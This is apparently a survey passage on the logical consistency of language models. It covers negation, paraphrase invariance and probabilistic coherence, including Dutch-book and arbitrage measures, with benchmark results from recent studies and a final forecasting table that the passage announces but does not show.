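
Many models favored one answer. Qwen3 0.6B said yes to nearly everything, negated or not. To expose this bias, the benchmark scores each model by the lower of its accuracy on questions where yes is right and its accuracy on questions where no is right. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. The bias also appeared on questions without negation, so it wasn't a reaction to "not". The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and the same models may do better with it on.

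Language models tend strongly to agree when asked questions like "Is it not correct that…?" On matched questions, accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

### Probabilities that don't sum to 1

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the probability form on 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. In one set of items, the label says whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which makes 480 pairs. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They read Qwen's probabilities both from the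 first token of its answer and from a number it wrote down.

| System | Average size of δ | Pairs with δ beyond ±0.1 | Pairs with both probabilities on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 66.5% | 41.7% |

The last two rows come from the same model and the same questions, so a complement discrepancy depends partly on how the answer is read. Qwen's written numbers summed to slightly more than 1 on average, while its first-token probabilities summed to about 0.74. Jev's discrepancies were small but about five times what its variation between identical requests would produce. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for opposite outcomes summed to almost exactly 1, though the study used only one question format.

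Imel and Qi studied simulations in which many copies of a model play people who revise their opinions after hearing their neighbours'. Each copy sees a claim, its own current probability for the claim, the probabilities its neighbours report and sometimes evidence. To make the complementary request, they replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. On 2,304 requests from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's answers to the original and complementary requests summed to 1.18 on average.

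An average can hide errors because positive and negative discrepancies cancel. On 24 real claims that fact-checkers had refuted, Qwen's average δ was 0.02, but its average absolute δ was 0.29.

Imel and Qi then tested whether the models were reacting to negation or to any change of wording. They built 24 small worlds with exactly two outcomes each, such as a box that holds either a red or a blue token, and compared the complement discrepancy with the change that a paraphrase produced. The discrepancy was two to ten times larger in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The comparison is imperfect because a paraphrase keeps the numbers in the request while the complement changes them all. When the models were given the evidence, however, Qwen was exactly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs and Llama on 210.

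Chance variation between answers explains little of the discrepancy between a claim's probability and its negation's. When Llama could see the evidence, the sum of its two answers differed from 1 by 0.168 after averaging 80 draws per request, compared with 0.184 for single draws. Reminding the models that the two probabilities must sum to 1 helped Gemma but raised Qwen's discrepancy by about 0.1 when there was no evidence. Averaging each answer with 1 minus its partner forces the sum to 1, regardless of whether either answer was accurate.

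### A bias towards rejecting true statements

Catalán Gris and Gerdes asked GPT-5.2 to judge each of their syntax statements separately as true or false. It correctly rejected 89% of the simple negations, but it also rejected 48% of the original statements, which were true. They attribute this to caution more than to ignorance. Accuracy was 70% overall and 84% on answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.75, which gives their explanation some support.

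These figures also imply that GPT-5.2 rejected both sentences in at least 88 of the 235 pairs, or 37%, since it rejected about 114 originals and 209 negations. Not all of these are violations, because some of the negations, like the one about Warlpiri, are contraries of the original, and both sentences can be false. The prompt also offered no way to express doubt except a low confidence score. The test covered one model and one specialised subject, so the 48% is weak evidence of how often the model would reject true statements about medicines.

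### Misreading "not" or judging incoherently

A model may give inconsistent answers to P and ¬P because it misreads the negation, even if its opinion about the underlying claim is steady, or because its judgement is inconsistent even when it reads both sentences correctly. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these causes. If a model ignores the "not", it gives ¬P the same probability as P, so δ = 2F(P) − 1. That is 0.8 when the model is 90% sure of P, −0.8 when it gives P only 10%, and 0 when it is undecided. The inconsistency therefore grows with the model's confidence, and the model answers yes to both sentences when it accepts P and no to both when it rejects P. A general bias towards one answer instead pushes δ in the same direction whatever the model thinks of P.

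Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have misread "Is it not correct that…?", since it scored 17.5% where guessing would have given 50%. It always answered yes or no, so 82.5% of its answers would have been right if graded without the "not". That is close to its 78.5% on "Is it incorrect that…?", so its judgement probably changed little.

Qwen3.8-27B's first-token answers look more like a bias toward "no" than a misreading of negation. About 200 of the 480 pairs had both probabilities on the same side of 0.5, and in 196 of these both answers were no. A model that ignored "not" would also have answered yes twice for the labels it accepted. Jev doesn't fit the misreading pattern either, because its discrepancies were concentrated where it was uncertain.

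A more direct test describes the opposite outcome without using "not". Li and colleagues asked whether the label was "either Y or Z", which means "not X", and Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low for this as well. In Imel and Qi's main test, the opposite of "the token is red" was "the token is blue", and all three models still failed. Changing "blue" to "not red" increased the discrepancy for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. So "not" can add to the problem, but these models were incoherent even without it.

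Yoon and colleagues looked inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model, and found that a "not" can affect the model's processing but too weakly to outweigh an answer the model is confident in. One of the model's components attends to words like "Spain" to recall answers like "Madrid". When the model went on to change its answer, the "not" had cut this component's attention to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its answer, the cut was smaller, from 38.1% to 17.2%. Artificially strengthening the effect of the "not" changed about 42% of the repeated answers. Training the model to correct itself more when it had been more confident raised the share of changed answers from 47% to 85% on question sets outside the training data, and barely changed its scores on general ability tests.

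## Paraphrase invariance

Paraphrase invariance requires a model to give statements with the same meaning the same verdict or the same probability. This requirement is based on the idea that a belief is about the world. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore defines confidence over classes of equivalent questions, so a model whose confidence changes with the phrasing is responding to something other than meaning.

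The formula for this rule uses the sign ≡ for "means the same as", so anyone applying it must decide which statements are equivalent. This can be difficult even when two statements seem to mean the same thing. For example, if only a tenfold overdose of M harms the liver, "M can damage the liver" is true, but a pharmacist might reject "Liver damage is a possible side effect of M" because "side effect" usually refers to normal doses. A model may therefore be right to give the two statements different values, such as 0.7 and 0.65.

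### Who decides what counts as a paraphrase

An examiner can use a logical template to decide whether two wordings are equivalent, such as the rule that a statement is equivalent to its double negation. A program can apply the template without judging what the wordings mean. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether a fixed check could settle a given rule or whether it needed human-like judgement, and then reworded the rules with fixed templates. On borderline rules, Claude Opus changed its answer 33% of the time and GPT-4o 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on control cases. Every model was unstable under at least one rewording method, but how unstable it appeared depended partly on the method.

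Paraphrases can also be made from a list of synonyms, but this can make a model look very consistent. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), swapping synonyms in a prompt moved the model's annotations by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them by 16.5 points, and restructuring the clauses moved them by 8 to 28 points, depending on the phrasing used for comparison. Synonym lists also ignore context. "Side effect" and "adverse event" are often interchangeable, but in a clinical trial an adverse event is any harm that occurs during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

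People are better judges of ordinary meaning, but they are slow. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 53,966 questions, too many to reword by hand, so GPT-4o mini wrote five versions of each. Most large studies now use one model to write the rewordings and others to check them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests what models choose to protect first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. It kept a rewording only if two judge models independently accepted it. Four models showed no reliable change under the accepted rewordings.

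Model-written paraphrases can change the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), rewrites of complaints sometimes altered an amount, a degree of certainty or who was responsible. Removing the rewrites suspected of this left about 30 of every 36 versions. The rate at which GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, so altered facts explain little of that instability. The figures for Jev were similar but too uncertain to support the same conclusion.

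Results also depend on what the judge is asked. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a model check whether a reader who saw only the rewording would reach the same answer as a reader of the original. This test is looser than sameness of meaning, and their list of transformations includes "content removal" and "added ambiguity". One accepted rewording of an arithmetic problem about four books asks "How much less thick is the third book than the second book?", where the original stated that it was 5 mm less. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which counted as a failure. The reply was correct unless the rest of the rewording supplied the 5 mm. Using different models to write, check and grade the rewordings cut the average share of problems on which a correct answer was lost from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. Thakur and colleagues did not compare their checker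 with human judgement.

Some pairs of prompts are hard to classify as paraphrases, even for a careful person. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares neutral questions, such as which name is better for a cat, with versions like "Luna is the better choice, right?" Across 45 models, adding "right?" changed the agreement rate by between −32 and +32 percentage points. Both versions concern the same claim, but the second also reveals what the user hopes to hear. A changed answer breaks paraphrase invariance if prompts count as paraphrases whenever they concern the same claim, but not if they must also match in how the user asks.

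### Exact relations and ordinary speech

A relation like double negation can be written as a formula. A model that breaks the rule has therefore provably contradicted itself, and it is at least clear what a proof of invariance over every input would have to show. But people rarely phrase questions as double negatives. They vary their vocabulary, word order and tone, and no formula picks out the variations that preserve meaning. An examiner who wants to cover ordinary speech has to rely on a judge to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing, and a contradiction is then only as certain as that judgment.

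The judge's errors also accumulate across a set of rewordings. If 3% of accepted rewordings change the meaning and the errors are independent, a set of eight contains at least one bad rewording with probability 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. A claim that a model contradicted itself somewhere in a set therefore needs a much more accurate judge than a claim about the average pair. Using a fixed list of rewordings that people have checked avoids most of this uncertainty but leaves all other wordings untested.

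### The chain problem

Requiring the same verdict whenever two sentences differ by a small edit would let an examiner avoid judging meaning, but it would force the model to give every sentence the same verdict. This is because a series of small edits can connect any two sentences. For example, replacing one word at a time turns "M can damage the liver" into "Paris is in northern France", by way of strings such as "Paris is damage the liver". If no single edit may change the verdict, both sentences must get the same one.

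*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) describes the same problem for neural networks in general. Image classifiers are commonly required to give the same class to all inputs within a fixed distance of a known image, a region called a ball. Boetius and Leue point out that requiring this of every ball forces the network to give the same output for all inputs, because the balls overlap and an input in the overlap must get the same class as every other input in both balls.

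Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, show formally that a classifier on real-valued inputs that gives at least two different answers cannot satisfy the requirement everywhere, meaning that its answer cannot stay the same within a fixed radius of every input, however small the radius. The straight line between any two inputs can be cut into steps shorter than the radius, and the answer may not change on any step, so both inputs must get the same answer. They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are futile, which is too strong for weaker versions of the requirement. Boetius and Leue note that researchers had already verified some of these for whole networks.

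One weaker version allows a small change per edit. If d(φ, ψ) is the number of one-word edits between two statements, a tolerance of 0.01 gives

$$|F(\varphi) - F(\psi)| \le 0.01 \cdot d(\varphi,\psi)$$

The rule lets the probabilities of two sentences differ by at most 0.01 per edit, so at 100 edits it permits any difference. For short sentences it is far too strict. The sentences about M and Paris are five edits apart, so their probabilities could differ by at most 0.05. The rule also conflicts with negation consistency. Changing "can" to "cannot" is one edit, so the probabilities of "M can damage the liver" and "M cannot damage the liver" must be within 0.01 of each other. They must also sum to 1, so both must be between 0.495 and 0.505, whatever the evidence about M.

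*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, proposes an extra output, ⊥, which means "not robust here". If two nearby inputs get different outputs, at least one of the outputs must be ⊥. A chain of inputs from yes to no can then pass through a stretch of ⊥ answers, ideally at strings like "Paris is damage the liver", which nobody needs the model to judge. The extra output is a form of refusal, and a network that gives it to every input satisfies the rule trivially. But if inputs one edit apart count as nearby, "can" and "cannot" are still neighbours, and the model would have to answer ⊥ to at least one of the two statements about M. For text, the extra output only helps if nearness is measured by similarity in meaning.

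If every rewording in a chain preserves the meaning exactly, the last sentence means the same as the first. The meaning can drift when a judge accepts near-matches. A lenient judge might accept each step from "M can damage the liver" to "M can harm the liver", then "M can affect the liver", then "M can help the liver". An examiner should therefore reword only the original sentence and compare each rewording with it.

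### Rewording, resampling and changing the context

A model's verdict can change when the same prompt is repeated, when the question is reworded, or when the surrounding text changes. Repeating the prompt measures how much the verdict varies because of sampling at that temperature or, with greedy decoding, because of randomness in the hardware. Rewording the question measures how much the verdict depends on phrasing. Changing the context, for example by adding a persona or an earlier exchange, measures how much it depends on who seems to be asking and what came before. Dependence on context can be legitimate, since a patient who mentions heavy drinking may need a different answer about M.

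Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, compared rewording a question with resampling the answer. Four models answered about 400 questions on facts and arithmetic in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to two different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, correctness differed 6.6% of the time between repeats and 17.2% of the time between rewordings. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

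Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in one wording, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five correct answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Resampling one prompt can therefore underestimate the chance that a user who rephrases a question eventually gets a right answer, and overestimate the chance that they get one every time.

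Even if wording had no effect, the share of yes answers would vary between wordings by chance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) subtracts that expected variation. With n draws per wording, an average yes share of p and a sample variance s² between wordings, the estimated effect of wording is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \max\!\left(0,\; s^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)$$

Suppose that ten draws on each of four wordings of the statement about M give yes shares of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.024, and s² is only 0.007, so the estimated variance due to wording is zero. Shares of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 have the same average but a variance of 0.087. Subtracting 0.024 leaves 0.063, which is a standard deviation of about 0.25. When a model gives fewer than two valid answers, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the spread as undefined,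 not zero, so that refusal doesn't look like perfect stability.

Context can matter as much as wording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of the answers without a detectable change in accuracy. SlideChat, the most consistent system, changed a quarter of its answers when only a framing sentence varied. It is a separate question whether answers that stay the same under all these changes are more likely to be correct.

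### One inference in five forms

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests reformulations that have an exact logical relation to the original question. Its 1,750 questions form 350 families, each with an original and four reformulations. One original states that if it is raining, the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The contrapositive version begins "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." The other three use a double negative, ask whether the ground is not wet (which reverses the correct answer), and put the question in the passive voice. Models could answer yes, no or "cannot be determined".

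A family counts as consistent only if all five answers match the answer key, so a model also fails if its five answers are consistent with each other but wrong. The table gives percentages, and its last three columns show how often a model got both the original and that column's reformulation right.

| Model | Original right | All five right | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
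| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

Gu and Chen conclude that high accuracy does not imply invariance. Every model scored lower in the second column, but that column can never exceed the first, so the size of the gap matters more than its direction. GPT-5.4-mini got the original right and at least one reformulation wrong in 38.6% of the families, or about 135 of them, and each of these is a contradiction if the answer key is correct. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy on the originals but contradicted itself about a third as often.

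Telling the models to think step by step barely helped. This instruction, known as chain-of-thought prompting, raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency from 60.3% to 61.7%, which is within chance, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Switching on the models' built-in reasoning had much larger effects, but they went both ways, as GPT-5.4's percentages of consistent families show:

| Category (50 families each) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
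|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 86 | 100 |
| Syllogisms | 94 | 94 |
| De Morgan's laws ("not both" and "at least one not") | 100 | 100 |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92 | 20 |
| Inference in several steps | 100 | 100 |
| Nested negation | 50 | 94 |
| Conditional fallacies | 84 | 98 |

GPT-5.4 with reasoning on answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and all 119 answers were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen attribute this to excessive caution. If some questions involved a step from "all A are B" to "some A are B", the model might instead have applied a stricter standard of implication than the people who wrote the key. Most people would accept that step, but it is invalid in modern formal logic because there may be no A.

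The reformulations came from templates, and Gu and Chen checked them by hand without measuring how often two checkers agreed. They caution against reading the results as evidence about natural language. The near-perfect passive-voice scores in particular don't show that ordinary rewording is harmless.

### Ordinary rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same group that compared rewording with resampling, covers more natural variation. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions on facts and mathematics, and discarded versions that shared too many words with the original. A model judge and a separate program checked that the two versions asked for the same thing. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. Thirteen models answered with greedy decoding, and graders labelled each answer correct, incorrect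 or, on the factual questions, not attempted.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but in up to 47% of the sets a model's answers received at least two different labels. For GPT-4.1, the strongest model on most of the tests, this share ranged from 8% on hard mathematics problems to 30% on obscure facts. Gains and losses cancelled out in the averages. For example, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both on the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings, but the two labels differed on 23% of the questions. The labels also miss some conflicts, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect.

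Larger Qwen models were more consistent across rewordings in this study, whereas Thakur and colleagues report that stronger models lose far more from rewording than they gain. Much of that imbalance arises because stronger models have less room to improve. A model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points. The stronger models in their study still did better when a problem counted as solved only if the model solved every wording of it. By this measure, GPT-OSS-20B solved 38.0% of the school arithmetic problems and Mistral-7B solved 2.8%.

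All of these results are for older models. The newest in *Same Question, Different Answers* are the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 models, all from 2025, and Gu and Chen's April 2026 tests used a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models include GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol (*Frontier models need only one text*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, 2026). There is little evidence on paraphrase for models this recent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same moral verdict on nine or ten of ten reworded pairs, but ten pairs are too few to distinguish a model that fails a tenth of the time from one that almost never does.

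## Coherence across related questions

A model can pass every negation and paraphrase check and still give answers that can't all be right. Suppose exactly one of three parties will win an election, and a model answers no when asked about each party whether it will win. One of those answers must be wrong, but any two of them could both be right, because the third party might win.

As before, yes-or-no verdicts are coherent if at least one possible world makes them all right. Any fact that the examiner takes for granted, such as that exactly one party wins, limits which worlds count. Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution fits them all. This means that each world w can have a weight π(w), with no weight negative and all weights summing to 1, such that every statement's probability is the total weight of the worlds where it is true:

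$$F(\varphi) = \sum_{w \models \varphi} \pi(w)$$

Coherent probabilities can lead to contradictory verdicts when an examiner converts each one to a yes or no. If a model gives each of the three parties a one-third chance and the examiner reads every probability below 0.5 as a no, the examiner records three noes, which cannot all be correct. The same problem arises with long lists. A model that is 99% sure that each of 100 medicines is safe, and treats them as independent, should give only a 37% chance that all 100 are safe. The examiner would then record 100 yeses and a no to "all 100 are safe", which contradict each other.

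### The Dutch book argument

Suppose a bettor can buy or sell tickets on statements. Each ticket pays 1 if its statement is true, and its price is the probability the model gives that statement. A Dutch book is a set of trades that makes the bettor money in every possible world. If the model gives each of the three parties a 0.3 probability of winning, the bettor can buy all three tickets for 0.9 and collect 1 whoever wins.

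Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities for a finite set of statements are coherent exactly when they allow no Dutch book. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because, if a distribution fits the probabilities, every ticket's average payout under that distribution equals its price. Any set of trades then averages zero profit, so it can't win in every world.

The other half is geometric. The probabilities for n statements form a point in n-dimensional space. Each world is also a point, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one. The coherent points are the weighted averages of the worlds. They form a convex region, which a flat surface can always separate from a point outside it. The surface's orientation gives the bettor's stakes. For a statement and its negation, the region is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (0.7, 0.5) lies above this segment, so the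 bettor sells equal amounts of both tickets.

If a model passes, no further test of the same answers could show that they break the rules of probability, because the theorem works in both directions (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

A Dutch book proves that no probability distribution fits a model's answers, whether or not anyone trades. Chatbots don't bet, and a person could decline to bet against an incoherent one. That is a fair objection to the claim that incoherence costs money, but it doesn't affect the proof. The test doesn't measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) note in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is coherent.

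Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{w}\; \sum_i b_i\,\big(w(\varphi_i) - F(\varphi_i)\big)$$

Here bᵢ is the stake on statement φᵢ, negative for a sale, and w(φᵢ) is 1 if the statement is true in world w and 0 if not. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly when there are few worlds. The answer is also the smallest ε for which changing each probability by at most ε can make them all coherent. For 0.7 and 0.5 it is 0.1, since changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them coherent.

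One example concerns a stock's next-day return, measured in units of its usual daily variation. A model gave probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. Any two of these probabilities are consistent, but the first two should sum to the third, and they sum to 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of one on the wide range at these prices makes 0.011 whatever the stock does.

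### Why large sets are hard to check

The number of possible worlds doubles with every basic statement, so 300 statements give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Deciding whether a set of yes-or-no verdicts is coherent is the satisfiability problem of logic. If the verdicts are coherent, one world that matches all of them proves it, and a computer can check that world quickly. But every known method of finding such a world takes exponential time in the worst case. The problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

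Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988) that deciding whether some distribution fits the probabilities assigned to a list of statements is NP-complete, even when the statements are so simple that checking yes-or-no answers for consistency is easy.

An examiner can avoid the problem by choosing questions with few possible worlds. Andrews and Sarkar divide each day's return into four ranges, so one day has four possible worlds and four days have 256. Ten days would have over a million.

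The alternative is to check only small groups of answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint by Dragonevskiy (2026), shows that checking every linked group of up to k statements takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but that larger groups can expose violations that smaller ones miss. For example, if ten rival candidates each get a probability of 0.11, any nine of the probabilities sum to 0.99 and are coherent, but all ten sum to 1.1 and are not. Even a thousand statements form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, so the examiner needs to know in advance which statements bear on each other.

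### Where the links come from

Logic determines how formulas are related, but someone has to specify how factual claims are related, just as someone has to judge whether two wordings are paraphrases. Ranges of a single number, like the stock returns, are the safest source of related questions because arithmetic guarantees how they relate.

Paleka and colleagues started from separate questions, such as whether the United States will pass a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028 and whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy by then. GPT-4o combined them into one question, and another model call rejected combinations whose detailed terms didn't match the intended logic. A model also scored how relevant the questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the top 200 of 2,000 candidate combinations for each check. If a faulty combination isn't rejected, a perfectly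 coherent forecaster can fail the check.

Related questions can also come from existing labelled data. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) uses a dataset that records whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. If "bank" means the same in sentences A and B, and the same in B and C, it must mean the same in A and C. Models that classified the first two pairs correctly still got the third wrong about half the time. These were small models from before ChatGPT, such as BERT and GPT-2, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The paper also shows that a logical relation between answers can hold in one task and fail in another. For example, negating a true sentence about a footballer's new contract makes it false, but its topic is still sport.

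Some questions are related only through background knowledge. A model might say yes to "M can damage the pancreas" and no to "M can damage a gland" because it hasn't learned that the pancreas is a gland. In that case its answers are coherent, though at least one is wrong. Also asking "Is the pancreas a gland?" shows whether the answers are coherent, because a yes would make the three incompatible.

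Consistency is harder to check when one statement usually, but not always, implies another. Smith (2026), in *Flip It and Reverse It*, an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, tested four models on everyday decisions in six domains. One test changed the order of the options, and the other swapped the premise with the conclusion the model had chosen. The models were fully consistent in 46% to 66% of cases, and all four were more consistent when they rated the link between premise and conclusion as more likely. Smith attributes this to models seeing rare relationships less often in training.

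Part of the pattern may be sound reasoning, however. "If A, then B" implies "if not B, then not A", but "if A, then probably B" doesn't imply "if not B, then probably not A", so a model may be right to accept a claim of the second kind but reject its contrapositive. Suppose 95 of 100 patients take M, about nine in ten of those feel well, and the other five patients all feel well. Patients who take M probably feel well, yet every patient who feels unwell has taken M.

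### The arbitrage measure

A trader facing fixed prices could repeat a winning trade forever. Andrews and Sarkar prevent this by capping the total stake, whereas Paleka and colleagues let the price move as the trader buys. In their market, a trader who moves a statement's price from F to p earns ln p − ln F if the statement is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − F) if it is false. The violation is the largest total profit the trader can guarantee in every possible world.

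Suppose that a model gives 0.5 to P and 0.6 to its negation.

1. The trader chooses a probability p and moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which are coherent.
2. If P is true, the trader earns log(p/0.5) on P and log(p/0.4) on ¬P, where 0.4 is 1 − 0.6.
3. If P is false, the trader earns log((1 − p)/0.5) on P and log((1 − p)/0.6) on ¬P.
4. Raising p increases the profit in the first case and reduces it in the second, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where the two are equal. This happens at p ≈ 0.449, where the trader earns about 0.01 either way.

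The same steps give a general formula for negation:

$$V = -2\log\!\left(\sqrt{F(P)\,(1-F(\neg P))} + \sqrt{(1-F(P))\,F(\neg P)}\right)$$

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. The model that gave 0.7 and 0.5 to the statements about M fails, with a violation of 0.043. Small errors add little, and the pair 0.5 and 0.51 has a violation of only about 0.0001. Errors near certainty count for more. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a sum of 1 by the same 0.1 as the pair 0.5 and 0.6, but its violation is larger, at 0.057. This makes sense if a forecast of 1% should mean something quite different from a forecast of 11%.

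For paraphrases, F(Q) replaces 1 − F(¬P), so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 for equivalent questions give a violation of 0.095. The Cond check compares the forecast for "P and Q" with the product of F(P) and F(Q | P). If a model gives M a 60% chance of approval and a 50% chance of outselling its rival if approved, the chance of both should be 30%. A forecast of 40% gives a violation of 0.011, just over the threshold. If M isn't approved, the market cancels the trades on the conditional question.

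They also use a second measure, which they call frequentist, based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often an event occurs. A check fails if the forecasts are further from consistency than this sampling noise would explain, using a 99% interval. For negation the two thresholds nearly agree, since forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.59 for its negation just pass the frequentist test.

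### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues used these measures to test whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All the questions had been settled by late August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The forecasters were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview, most tested both with and without chain-of-thought prompting. Each forecaster answered 500 sets of linked questions per check, except o1-preview, which answered 50 because of its cost.

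Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25. The analysis excluded forecasters that scored above 0.25.

The table gives the correlation between each check's average arbitrage violation and the Brier score across forecasters, and the share of checks that o1-mini failed. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

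| Check | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures, sites | o1-mini failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% | 18% |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% | 57% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% | 48% |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% | 66% |
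| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | 45% |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | | |

The two checks that chain conditional probabilities, Cond and CondCond, correlated best with accuracy, at 0.69 to 0.92 across both question sets and both measures. Most of the other checks had unstable correlations. Negation predicted accuracy on questions from the forecasting sites, but on news questions the models that violated it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. ExpEvidence requires today's forecast to be the average of what the forecaster would say after learning whether Q happened. Its correlation on the forecasting sites was 0.20 with the arbitrage measure and 0.77 with the frequentist one.

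The correlation of 0.92 overstates the evidence, because it is the best of 40 correlations for single checks and was calculated from at most fifteen forecasters. Stronger models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so a test of general ability might predict accuracy too. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier score with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for news, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined.

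### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

The arbitrage calculation also produces a coherent set of probabilities, which are the prices to which the trader moves the market. Paleka and colleagues used these prices to build ArbitrageForecaster, which writes questions related to the one it has to answer, asks a base model all of them, and returns the trader's price for the original question.

This doesn't guarantee consistency even on the check it uses. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to its paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The repaired forecasts for the first two are about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Repeating the procedure on its own output helps, but each round multiplies the number of model calls. One round with all ten checks takes 49 calls per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question even with GPT-4o mini. The researchers therefore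 tried only a few checks. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on news questions after four rounds.

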